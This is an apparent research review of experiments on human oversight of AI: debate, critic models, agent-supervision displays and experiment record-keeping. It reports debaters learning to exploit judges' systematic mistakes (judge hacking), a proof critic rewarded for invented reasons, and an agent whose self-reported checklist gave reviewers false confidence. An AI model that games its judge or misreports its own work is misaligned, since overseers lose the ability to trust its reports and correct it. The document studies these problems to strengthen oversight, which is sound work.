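In the mixed rooms, one person exchanged short messages with two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, without being told who or what they were. The person's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference of three people out of 105. The researchers had given the two models opposite statements to defend, so the person couldn't get the right answer by siding with a majority of the models. This is a useful control for deference, but it also makes the discussion more like a second debate than human–AI teamwork. Models with the true belief had reached 98.8% accuracy after the debate but fell back to 88.4% after the discussion.

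### Judges with opposed beliefs

The COVID-19 experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* offers stronger evidence that people switch answers selectively, because its judges' initial accuracy was above 50%. It recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the pandemic and 34 sceptics, who together judged 448 debates and 448 assigned consultancies. In the debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. People changed their answer in 26% of sessions, and random changes at that rate would have lowered accuracy by 6.9 points instead of raising it by 6.9.

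Debate raised accuracy by seven points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. The 15.2% reported in the paper's abstract is the gap between mainstream judges' final accuracy after debate (71.1%) and after consultancy (55.9%). About half of that gap arose because consultancy made them less accurate. The gap for sceptics was 4.7 points, which was not significant. The difference between the two groups was not significant either. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that debate works better for people with one set of beliefs than another.

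Its consultancy sessions also allow a rough estimate of how open consultancy would have done. People gave the right verdict in 84% of sessions when GPT-4o argued for the truth and in 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If GPT-4o could choose its own side and chose correctly a share a of the time, then

estimated accuracy in open consultancy = 0.84a + 0.37(1 − a)

This reaches debate's 70.1% when a is about 70%. If GPT-4o, with its reference articles, could classify more than 70% of the claims correctly by itself, people might have done as well by asking for its opinion as they did with debate. The true threshold is probably somewhat higher, because Kenton and colleagues found that judges were worse at rejecting wrong answers the consultant had chosen than ones it had been assigned. Presumably, a question that misleads the consultant is also harder for the judge.

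### Debaters that learn the judge's mistakes

Researchers did not train the debaters against the human judges in any of these experiments. But the original purpose of debate is to train AI systems by rewarding the debater that wins. A debater trained this way will learn whatever wins, including how to exploit the judge's systematic mistakes (researchers call this judge hacking).

A judge's accuracy on ordinary questions gives little protection against a debater who steers disputes toward questions the judge gets wrong. Suppose a judge is wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions, and each debate narrows a complicated dispute to one small question for the judge to decide. If the debaters can influence which question that is, a dishonest one may learn to steer every dispute into that 1%.

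The evidence so far is mixed. When Khan and colleagues selected arguments for persuasiveness, model judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. That is encouraging for debate, but choosing the best of 16 drafts puts much less pressure on a judge than training does. They also found signs that people and models are misled by different arguments. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 differed greatly in how well they persuaded model judges, but human judges got very similar results with both. Debaters trained against a model judge might therefore learn to exploit mistakes that people don't make, and researchers would learn little about human mistakes from the training.

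Carro and colleagues describe two training studies from 2026, both with AI judges. In one, by Wells and colleagues, training against a weaker model made answers to math problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge. In the other, led by Kenton, debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

UK AISI proposed a debate protocol that tolerates some bad judging. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, but not that anyone knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may overrule the human's answers to any questions, up to the share ε. Alice can then win only with an argument that holds whichever answers Bob overrules, and such an argument should also hold despite the human's real mistakes. Bob can't list every question in advance,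 so a frozen copy of Bob is used to decide whether to overrule the human on each question, and random samples are used to check that the copy doesn't overrule too many.

It is hard to say which questions the share refers to. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet but on most of the strange ones that trained debaters produce. A commenter raised the opposite problem, that Bob could concentrate all the allowed errors on the few questions that matter to the dispute and so defeat a true statement. They also asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. One suggestion in reply was to give larger teams of experts more time to check a sample. Another was to raise ε until debates stop producing useful work and then lower it a little, which would base the figure on what is practical rather than what is safe.

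Another proposed defence is a varied jury, since a trick that works on one judge may fail on another. Carro and colleagues tested panels of model judges and found that discussion raised the accuracy of seven varied models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In panels of identical models, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. The varied panels combined different models with different demographic personas, so either could explain the improvement. The debaters were untrained and defended fixed statements, so none had yet tried to find a mistake that the whole jury shared.

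## What do critique experiments show about the human reviewer?

The reviewer of a critique can add faults that the critic missed and remove any listed faults that don't exist. A study that counts only the real faults in the final list doesn't measure these removals.

### Real faults and invented faults

Suppose a program has ten faults, and three reviewers each write a list.

| Who writes the list | Real faults listed | Invented faults listed | Share of the list that is real |
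|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Critic alone | 7 | 6 | 54% |
| Person with the critic | 7 | 2 | 78% |

The person and the AI critic together found no more real faults than the critic alone. But a programmer who works through the team's list follows two false leads, compared with six on the critic's list.

A critic can usually find more real faults by listing more possible ones, so the number of real faults it finds means little unless we also know how many false ones it listed. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71 of them, and all the AI reviewers together found 93. Litvak didn't count false positives, so we don't know how many an editor would have to read to get the extra 22 real errors.

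Invented faults are also harder to count, because someone has to confirm that each one doesn't exist. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated a study in which AI reviewers had apparently rejected 60.7% of correct programs, and found that the original code never ran the tests for one of the benchmarks. Farrag's own reviewers rejected 20.3% of "correct" programs under the original scoring, but only 5.9% with corrected labels. The figure was 3.7% when they gave only a verdict, without explaining or fixing the fault. Asking a critic for more detail can therefore produce more false alarms, although here it also produced working fixes for most of the buggy programs.

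### Critiques of summaries

In the 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people listed as many faults as they could in summaries of stories and articles. They listed about 50% more when they had eight model-written critiques to draw on. Some summaries contained a hard-to-spot flaw that the writer had included deliberately, and for these the writer later judged which of the listed faults were valid.

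| Deliberately misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer found the intended flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid faults per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of listed faults that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Invalid faults per summary (calculated) | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

The share of faults that were valid hardly changed, so the extra faults were about as likely to be valid as the ones people found unaided. But because the lists were longer, they also contained more invalid faults.

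Most of the faults on the assisted lists came straight from the model, and people edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. Saunders and colleagues didn't score the model's eight critiques on their own for this task, so we can't tell how much people improved the list by choosing among them. In a separate test, people rated the model's critiques as helpful less often than human-written ones, so the eight probably included some bad ones that people could remove.

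### OpenAI's critic for code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) included the critic-alone arm in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on faults in code, and compared its critiques with those of paid contractors. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. In the team arm, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Other contractors rated the critiques without knowing their source.

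Contractors inserted some of the bugs, which were subtle, into ChatGPT's code and checked that a critic missed each one at least once in three attempts, so these bugs were unusually hard for a critic. The other bugs had occurred naturally and were unusually easy for people, because an earlier human rater had already spotted them. Even so, CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, and raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

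The team comparison used the naturally occurring bugs.

| | Contractors alone | CriticGPT alone | Contractors with CriticGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered all clear and severe faults | Least often | More often | About as often as CriticGPT |
| Invented faults and trivial complaints | Fewest | Most | In between |
| Preferred to a contractor's critique | – | 62.8% | 60.4% |

Contractors working with CriticGPT found about as many problems as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they seem to have contributed mainly by filtering its output.

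The preference rates show no benefit from this filtering. The 2.4-point gap is about the size of the standard error on either figure, so the team and CriticGPT are indistinguishable. This is surprising, because raters had instructions to favour critiques that were accurate and free of trivial complaints. Raters may have noticed the invented faults without minding them much.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors agreed 24% of the time that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second contractor lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. Part of this difference arises because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT flagged, while the 6% wasn't limited to those answers. About three-quarters of CriticGPT's reports didn't lead to a much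 lower rating, so people had a lot to filter.

In another experiment, critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference to how accurately contractors judged code. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem passed the tests, without running any code. The researchers suspect the critic was at a disadvantage because they had sampled many solutions to get each pair but only one critique per solution.

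### Could a stricter critic do the same filtering?

Any critic will invent fewer faults if it reports fewer faults. To show that the human filter adds something, researchers have to compare the team with a critic that is strict enough to invent faults at the same rate:

human contribution from filtering = real faults found by the team − real faults found by the critic at the team's rate of invented faults

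In the example with ten faults, the team listed seven real faults and two invented ones. The researchers could make the critic stricter until it also invents only two. If it then lists five real faults, the person's filtering added two real faults. If it still lists seven, changing the critic's settings would have achieved the same result as the person's filtering.

McAleese and colleagues made a version of this comparison. Their method generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer, and a second model, trained to predict human ratings, scored them. The method then chose the critique with the highest value of

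predicted rating + length setting × number of passages criticised

CriticGPT's four length settings produced critiques that commented on an average of two, three, four or five passages. Longer critiques covered more real faults but were more likely to contain an invented fault or trivial complaint. At the same rate of invented faults, the human-CriticGPT team wrote more comprehensive critiques than CriticGPT alone did at any length. This is the best evidence from the critique experiments that human filtering improves critiques in a way that making CriticGPT stricter can't.

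However, some of the contractors' advantage may have come from their tools, since they could run the code and consult manuals while CriticGPT only read the question and the answer. The length setting is also a crude filter, because it selects among whole critiques and doesn't check each comment. Raters judged whether a critique contained at least one invented fault, so deleting four out of five invented faults would barely have changed the rating.

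### A second model as the filter

A second model can also check the faults one by one. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to find faults in mathematical proofs and give each proof a score. At first, training rewarded only the score, so the model could earn full marks for a flawed proof while inventing the reasons. They then trained a second model to check whether the named faults existed and justified the score, and rewarded the first model for passing that check. The average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained equally accurate. (The second model also supplied these quality ratings, so they may flatter a critic trained to satisfy it.)

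Shao and colleagues then used the two models to label new proofs. The critic examined each proof many times, and a reported fault counted only if most of the second model's checks confirmed it. This procedure replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with experts' in spot checks. People may therefore not be needed to filter a critic's reports, at least for mathematical proofs.

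A model filter can still pass a critique that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) scored models on whether they rejected flawed proofs, then on whether they also identified the actual error. The stricter scoring lowered their average success on flawed proofs by 12.3 points. The best model tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, succeeded on 55.8% of them.

Another option is for people to check only what the filter flags. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how a second model screened AI-written paper reviews for problems at the AAAI-26 conference, and the organisers then read the reviews it had flagged. This saves work, but people never see the problems that the second model misses.

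McAleese and colleagues gave CriticGPT neither a second model to check each fault nor the ability to run code, so a stronger test of human filtering would compare the team with a critic that has both.

### What reviewers do with the list

Critiques can also change how hard people look for other faults. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers review short programs with planted faults. They asked each to review three: one unaided, one starting from a review by GPT-4, and one starting from a review that listed every planted fault. The researchers had written the complete review but presented it as AI-generated. Most developers finished at least two programs. The table gives averages for 24 reviews in each condition.

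| | Unaided | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review they received | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues they kept from it | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues they added (calculated) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |

Developers kept essentially all the real faults in the complete review but dropped about a fifth of the issues in GPT-4's reviews, so they weren't accepting everything. They found a median of 50% of the planted faults whether they started from GPT-4's review or worked unaided, and GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% on average. The extra issues in their final reviews were mostly minor.

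The critic seems to have replaced some of the developers' own searching. When developers had a ready-made review, they mostly looked at the lines it mentioned, and different developers' reviews of the same program became more alike. They didn't save time. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted their own, which would also record what the person found unaided.

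Worledge and colleagues' 2026 study of default judgments is probably the most useful of the newer experiments, because it includes an AI-alone arm. The published results don't separate the AI's missed defects from its false alarms, but every case in the sample met two of the seven legal requirements, so any error on those two was a false alarm. Based on the published accuracy figures, the AI alone raised about 12 false alarms on these two requirements, students alone about 16, and students with the AI about 6.

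The students therefore seem to have removed about half of the AI's false alarms. The counts are small, and rounding could shift each by a case or two. An AI that flagged defects less readily might have avoided the same false alarms, and it could not have missed any real defects here because there were none. The other five requirements included real defects, so a matched comparison would have to use those.

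### Faults that only people raise

In some kinds of review, people find many faults that AI critics miss. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of the files that tell AI agents how to behave. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 concerns that experts judged valid. Three AI reviewers given the same changes found between 1.3% and 3.9% of them. About 24.6% of the human comments were about missing content, compared with 5.4% of the AI comments. In Litvak's experiment too, the seven errors that no AI found were all omissions.

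These recovery rates probably exaggerate how distinctive the human contribution is. The test measured recovery against concerns raised by one group of people, and a second group might also have missed many of them. AI reviewers also raise valid points that people don't. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that ChatGPT repeated only 10% of human reviewers' comments, but about 40% of the many other issues it raised were meaningful.

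A different AI may also find some of the errors that the first one misses. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the best model found 71.6% of planted errors, and several models together found 83.3%. Before crediting a person with finding errors that the AI missed, researchers should therefore check whether a different AI would have found them too.

### Checking an agent's work

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that by late 2025, AI was writing more code than people could check thoroughly. OpenAI uses an automated reviewer on all its internal code changes, and Trębacz reported in a talk of the same name that 80% of reactions to it were positive. Trębacz also warned that developers may rely on it too much. Positive reactions can't rule this out, since nobody reacts to a fault that both the automated reviewer and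 the developer missed.

When an agent browses the web or carries out a long task, people may have to check dozens of actions as well as the result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies at Microsoft Research to find out which displays help people do this. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

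In the first study, people supervised an agent through its normal display, which lists every action with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

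The second study tried three shorter displays on tasks that the agent had already finished.

| Display | What it showed | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps in order | 39% | 92% |
| Citation | A short justification linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% |

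People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. This may explain why the flowchart did worst, since people can miss a mistake in one step when the series of steps looks sensible. However, each display had its own three tasks, so the errors shown with the flowchart may have been harder to find.

The final study compared the original interface with a new one that combined the specification with the full record of actions. Each person judged four answers with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the published averages.

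| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught no more errors with the new interface than with the original. The four-point difference in accuracy comes from two right answers that people rejected with the original interface. With the new interface, people caught errors faster, but they were also more confident when they missed one. Both effects are uncertain because there were so few participants. The confidence interval for the time saving includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes it.

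The extra confidence may have come from the checklist itself. The researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green check mark. People who relied on the check marks were trusting the agent's assessment of its own work. An independent critic might have caught some of those errors, but the study didn't include a checklist filled in by one.

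## What should an experiment record?

A judge can reach the right verdict because they already knew the answer, because the AI supplied it, or because they found evidence during the session. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they recorded what happened before the verdict. Most of these records are easy to collect at the time, but nobody can reconstruct them afterwards.

| Record | What researchers can learn from it |
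|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence before any AI output | Whether the judge already had the answer |
| The exact AI output shown, with the model version and settings | Whether the judge saw the same answer that the AI gave alone |
| Every later verdict, with confidence | Which step changed the judge's mind |
| Messages sent, and pages and evidence opened | Whether the judge looked at anything that could expose an error |
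| Time spent on each step | Whether the judge had time to read what they opened |
| The judge's stated reason | Whether the verdict rests on a fact, on trust in the AI or on a slip |
| The AI's own answer to the same item, from several runs | What the verdict would have been without the judge |

The judge's first verdict matters most when it differs from the AI's answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if the two agree, we can't tell whether the judge relied on the AI or kept their own view.

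Confidence adds information to the verdict. In an experiment with visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues looked at 206 cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer, after adjusting for whether the person and the AI were right.

An experiment should record the AI's output word for word because a model's answer can change between the AI-alone arm and the session. Without transcripts, Recchia's team would have credited the judges in *Confirmation bias* with corrections that GPT-3.5 had made itself during the chat. The judges' written notes also helped the team find verdicts entered by mistake.

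### One judgment, line by line

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) includes a task for programmers in which an AI agent writes a function that calculates how much each member owes. The faulty version ignores refunds instead of subtracting them. The invented log below follows a judge who must decide, with help from an AI reviewer, whether that function is correct.

| Time | Event |
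|---|---|
| 0:00 | Opens the requirements and the function |
| 2:10 | First verdict: correct, 60% confident |
| 2:15 | The AI's review appears and calls the function correct (full text and model version saved) |
| 3:00 | Second verdict: correct, 85% confident |
| 3:20 | Asks the AI to check again, and it repeats its verdict |
| 4:00 | Runs the example supplied with the task, and the output is as expected |
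| 4:40 | Reopens the requirements at the line about refunds, then types nothing for 90 seconds |
| 6:10 | Tests a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund, and the output is $50 |
| 6:40 | Final verdict: incorrect, 95% confident |
| 7:00 | Stated reason: a full refund should leave nothing to pay |
| Separate runs | The AI reviewer, working alone, calls the function correct nine times out of ten |

At 2:10 the judge has read the requirements and the function but has the wrong answer, so prior knowledge can't explain the final verdict. The AI's review is also wrong, and by 3:00 the judge is 25 points more confident in the wrong answer. If the session had stopped there, it would have counted as a missed error, but the judge had already missed it before seeing the review.

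The request at 3:20 would count as checking in any tally of activity, although it produced no new evidence. The supplied example couldn't have exposed the fault either, because it contains no refund. The judge went quiet at 4:40, and the test that followed suggests they were thinking, though they may have been looking at their phone.

That test is the first event in the log that shows the fault. The verdict changes 30 seconds later, and the stated reason refers to the same fact. People can invent reasons afterwards, so the order of events and the stated reason together are better evidence than either alone. The separate runs make it unlikely that asking the AI once more would have fixed the mistake.

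A shorter record, with only the first verdict, the AI's answer and the final verdict, would show that the judge and the AI were both wrong at first and the judge ended up right, but not whether the judge had corrected the mistake or just clicked the wrong button.

### Does deciding first change the decision?

Asking for a first verdict may change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. A judge who has to commit may think harder about the question, or may become attached to that first answer. Many experiments on AI advice still ask for a judgment, show the advice and then ask again. *First Impressions* (2026) used this design too.

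Asking people to commit to an answer before they get AI help may make them think more carefully. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who found that "cognitive forcing", which makes people think more deliberately before or during AI help, can reduce over-reliance. But committing to an answer first is not enough to prevent deference. Everyone in the first study of *Confirmation bias* gave probabilities before the chat, and the probability they assigned to the model's answer still rose from an estimated 53% to 81%.

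Researchers can measure how far people move with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has moved halfway to the AI's estimate, a weight of 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology experts, the average weight was 0.51. The experts also seemed to rely on the AI more under time pressure. An average of 0.51 could result from anchoring to the first estimate, to the AI's estimate or to both, and we can't tell from it what the experts would have said if nobody had asked them for an estimate first.

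To find that out, researchers can let a random subset of judges skip the first verdict. The subset can be fairly small. If a fifth of the judges skip it, the estimated effect of asking for a first verdict is only 25% less precise than with an even split, and the researchers still have first verdicts from the rest.

Suppose an experiment has 1,000 independent judgments of wrong AI answers and a catch rate of around 40%. If a fifth of the judgments are in the skipping group, the margin of error on the difference in catch rates is about 7.6 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for an even split. Neither design would detect an effect of two or three points.

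It is safer to have some people skip the initial answer on every item than to have everyone skip it on some items, because someone who has answered first on ten items may silently do the same on the eleventh. A separate group working without AI can provide the unaided accuracy for each item.

### Checks that couldn't find the fault

Dissanayake and colleagues collected nearly all of these records, along with eye movements and heart rate, from 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each person completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault and failed the automatic checks in two, and had a silent fault but passed the checks in two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

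The researchers distinguish three kinds of oversight that other studies often treat as one. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as running tests or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the fault. The table covers the 71 silent-fault tasks that had a usable outcome.

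| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(People fixed two more faults without passing through all these stages, which makes 28 in total, or 39%.)

A count of activity would have shown some oversight in 92% of these tasks. But in about half of them, people never produced the evidence that would have exposed the fault. They reran the supplied example, or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In five more tasks, the evidence was on the screen and they misread it.

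Professional developers take similar shortcuts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of software agents and found that some treated test results as guarantees that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so we don't know how common this is elsewhere.

Confidence ratings did not help identify the failures, because people rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they left the fault in place. Ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, at least when comparing ratings from the same person. Sixteen people fixed one silent fault and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. However, they gave these ratings after the task, and finding a fault may itself make people feel thorough.

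Time was a better sign of whether people had caught the fault. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught it and 5.8 on those where they missed it. Some of the difference must be the time it took to repair the code, so researchers should record when the judge first notices a fault as well as when they finish. People who fixed the fault also spent a larger share of the task without typing (62% against 43%). Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably separate success from failure, so an ordinary log with timestamps was more useful than the sensors.

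The log also showed an improvement that a count of checks would have missed. After three tasks, people saw how well their solutions had performed. In the second round they were no more likely to do extra checking, but they recognised 54% of the silent faults, up from 31%, apparently because they targeted their checks better and read the results more accurately.

To classify the checks, a researcher had to read 216 messages and the code people had run. A second researcher independently classified about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first 75% of the time, so deciding whether a check was relevant is partly a matter of judgment. That decision is much easier when the experimenters know what the fault is. The catch rate also ranged from 8% to 75% across the six planted faults, so the overall rate of 39% is weak evidence of how often people would catch other faults.

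### What people say they would delegate

In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked people how much they would leave to an AI. Fifty-six students and other members of an Italian technical university each watched seven short videos, which gave 392 observations. For each video, they answered a question about the order of events, saw a response presented as an AI's, and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4. They then said what they would do if they needed a similar video summarised.

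People chose to use the AI but verify its output in 58.7% of cases, to reject its help in 29.1% and to delegate fully in 12.2%. When someone's trust was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a higher level of delegation were about 15 times greater. But people still chose to verify or reject in 79% of the cases where trust was 3 or 4, so a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for a record of what they did.

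A statement of intent is weak evidence of what people would do. Nobody in the study handed over any work, and "use with verification" could mean anything from glancing at the answer to fully reconstructing it. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* nearly always did some verification, but it often achieved nothing.

The study has other limits. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to versions of the website, the groups were small and uneven, and there was no power analysis. People also became more willing to delegate as the session went on, with the odds rising by about 22% per task, but this could reflect learning, habit or fatigue.

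Chiatti and colleagues propose that future experiments log three aspects of real delegation: how much of the task a person hands over, what they check afterwards, and whether they take back control when something goes wrong. Someone who hands over a large part of the task but recovers quickly from an error may be overseeing better than someone who hands over a small part and never checks it. Chiatti and colleagues have not yet built or tested this log.

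### When the human-alone judge has a chatbot open

All the comparisons between arms assume that people in the human-alone arm don't use AI. Suppose unaided people would be right 60% of the time, a public chatbot 85%, and assisted judges 82%. If some people in the human-alone arm secretly copy the chatbot, that arm's score rises and assistance appears to help less than it does.

| Share secretly copying a chatbot | Measured accuracy of people "alone" | Apparent gain from AI help |
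|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 22 points |
| 8% | 62% | 20 points |
| 30% | 67.5% | 14.5 points |
| 84% | 81% | 1 point |

If a judge in the assisted arm secretly consults a better AI to correct the experiment's AI, the researchers will record the correction as a human contribution.

The newest estimates come from *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), which surveyed 250 people in the United States about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. In its basic five-minute survey, 8% of participants on the recruitment site Prolific appeared to have used AI for their written answers, compared with 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 19%. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may not have been separate people.

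Most of the earlier estimates of AI use that Xu and Malkin review fall between 21% and 46%. For example, 34% of participants in one survey admitted using AI, and another team estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used it on a summarising task. The studies used different methods and participants, so they don't establish a trend. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) notes that text classifiers, behavioural signs and self-reports give different results.

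Xu and Malkin mainly looked for copying and pasting. They flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, people who pasted something for every written question, and people who admitted using AI. Nobody on Prolific admitted it. Fast completion wasn't a useful warning sign, since the suspected AI users took longer than the others, if anything. The researchers had no independent way to check who had used AI, so they couldn't measure how many users they missed.

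Their method would probably miss more chatbot use in an oversight experiment, because a judge who only has to choose between two answers can read a chatbot's reply on a phone and click without pasting anything. Researchers also often pay for accuracy in these experiments, which gives judges another reason to look for help.

Attempts to stop participants from using AI had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked people on Prolific to agree not to use AI, suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none, a difference that could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting instead. Suspected use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of responses were now useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

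AI agents that operate a web browser can complete a whole survey without the participant. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin tested three of them. When the survey asked for human answers only, the agents from Google and Anthropic refused every time, while Perplexity's finished in 7 of 30 attempts. Agents that did finish nearly always said they were AI when the survey asked. The request and the question both take very little effort to include, but they may not work against newer agents or agents whose users tell them to lie.

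### Recording the screen

Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording as a last resort. In the second study in *Confirmation bias*, freelancers recorded their screens while they researched GPT-4's answers online. They also moved a probability slider before seeing each answer, after seeing it and after doing their research. With 106 people, 48 questions and about 20 minutes of research per question, that could produce around 1,700 hours of video.

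There was too much video to watch, so Recchia's team tried to turn the recordings into text automatically. Their first system looked for changes between frames, read the words on the screen and asked GPT-4 to describe what the user had done. They compared its output with their own notes on three videos. Only 19% to 37% of the events it reported were correct, and it found only 24% to 30% of the events in their notes. It had particular trouble with typing, new tabs and pages that changed by themselves.

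The second system used GPT-4o-mini to transcribe each frame that differed from the one before, and recorded only the page visited and the visible text. The researchers thought the results were much better but had no suitable notes to measure them against. Newer models would probably do better again. A team that relies on automatic transcripts should still check a sample by hand, and having the browser log page addresses is simpler than reading them from a video.

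The researchers had banned generative AI, but a screen recording can't show whether a participant used it on a second device. It also may not show who is at the keyboard. At least one participant passed the work to somebody else, which the rules allowed. If two people share one participant number, the records of skill, practice and background no longer describe a single judge. Researchers should either forbid substitutions or record who made each judgment.

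### What to report

A published experiment should include at least the following.

- The preregistration, which is a dated public plan of the hypotheses and analysis, and every departure from it. Recchia and colleagues list theirs in an appendix, including a mid-study change in pay and an unassisted group that they had not planned.
- The number of people and judgments excluded, the rule for excluding them, and whether the researchers chose that rule before seeing the results. If they remove suspected chatbot users, they should apply the same rule in every arm and also give the results with those people included.
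- Item-level data, with one row per judgment giving the judge, the item, the arm, the AI's answer and each verdict. Recchia's team could reanalyse the 2022 chat experiment only because Bowman's team shared its data.
- An analysis with judges and items as random effects, which allows for some judges being better and some items harder than others. In the freelancer study, items varied about three times as much as people did. Starting from 50%, an item one standard deviation easier than average would raise the probability on the right answer to about 70%, while a judge one standard deviation better would raise it to about 57%. Such models need enough data. With only four questions per person, some of the fuller models in Recchia's first study failed to produce a usable result.
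- Accuracy on the AI's right and wrong answers separately, with the number of different AI errors behind the catch rate. The 106 freelancers made thousands of judgments, but GPT-4 had been wrong on only 12 of their 48 questions.

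## When is human approval oversight and not rubber-stamping?

Outside the laboratory, the only record of a human review is often the approval itself. The share of outputs a reviewer approves is very weak evidence of whether they checked anything. If an AI is right on 97 of 100 outputs, a reviewer who catches every error approves 97, and one who approves everything without checking approves 100.

| Reviewer | Outputs approved | AI errors stopped | Right outputs rejected |
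|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 97 | 3 | 0 |
| Approves everything | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects three at random | 97 | about 0.1 | about 2.9 |

The perfect reviewer and the one who rejects at random have the same approval rate. Over a short period, a perfect reviewer can also look like one who approves everything. A batch of 20 outputs from this AI has a 54% chance of containing no errors, and in that case both of these reviewers would approve all 20.

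### Would a wrong output have changed the verdict?

An approval is oversight only if the reviewer would have withheld it had the AI's output been wrong in a way that matters. We can't observe this for a single approval, because the reviewer saw only one version of the output. Researchers can estimate it for a group by giving some reviewers the correct output and others the same output with a serious planted error:

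responsiveness = share of wrong versions rejected − share of right versions rejected

For accept-or-reject decisions, the score is the catch rate minus the wrongful override rate. A perfect reviewer scores 100 points. Someone who approves everything scores zero, and someone who rejects at random scores zero on average. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker propose a similar approach that uses sensitivity and bias.

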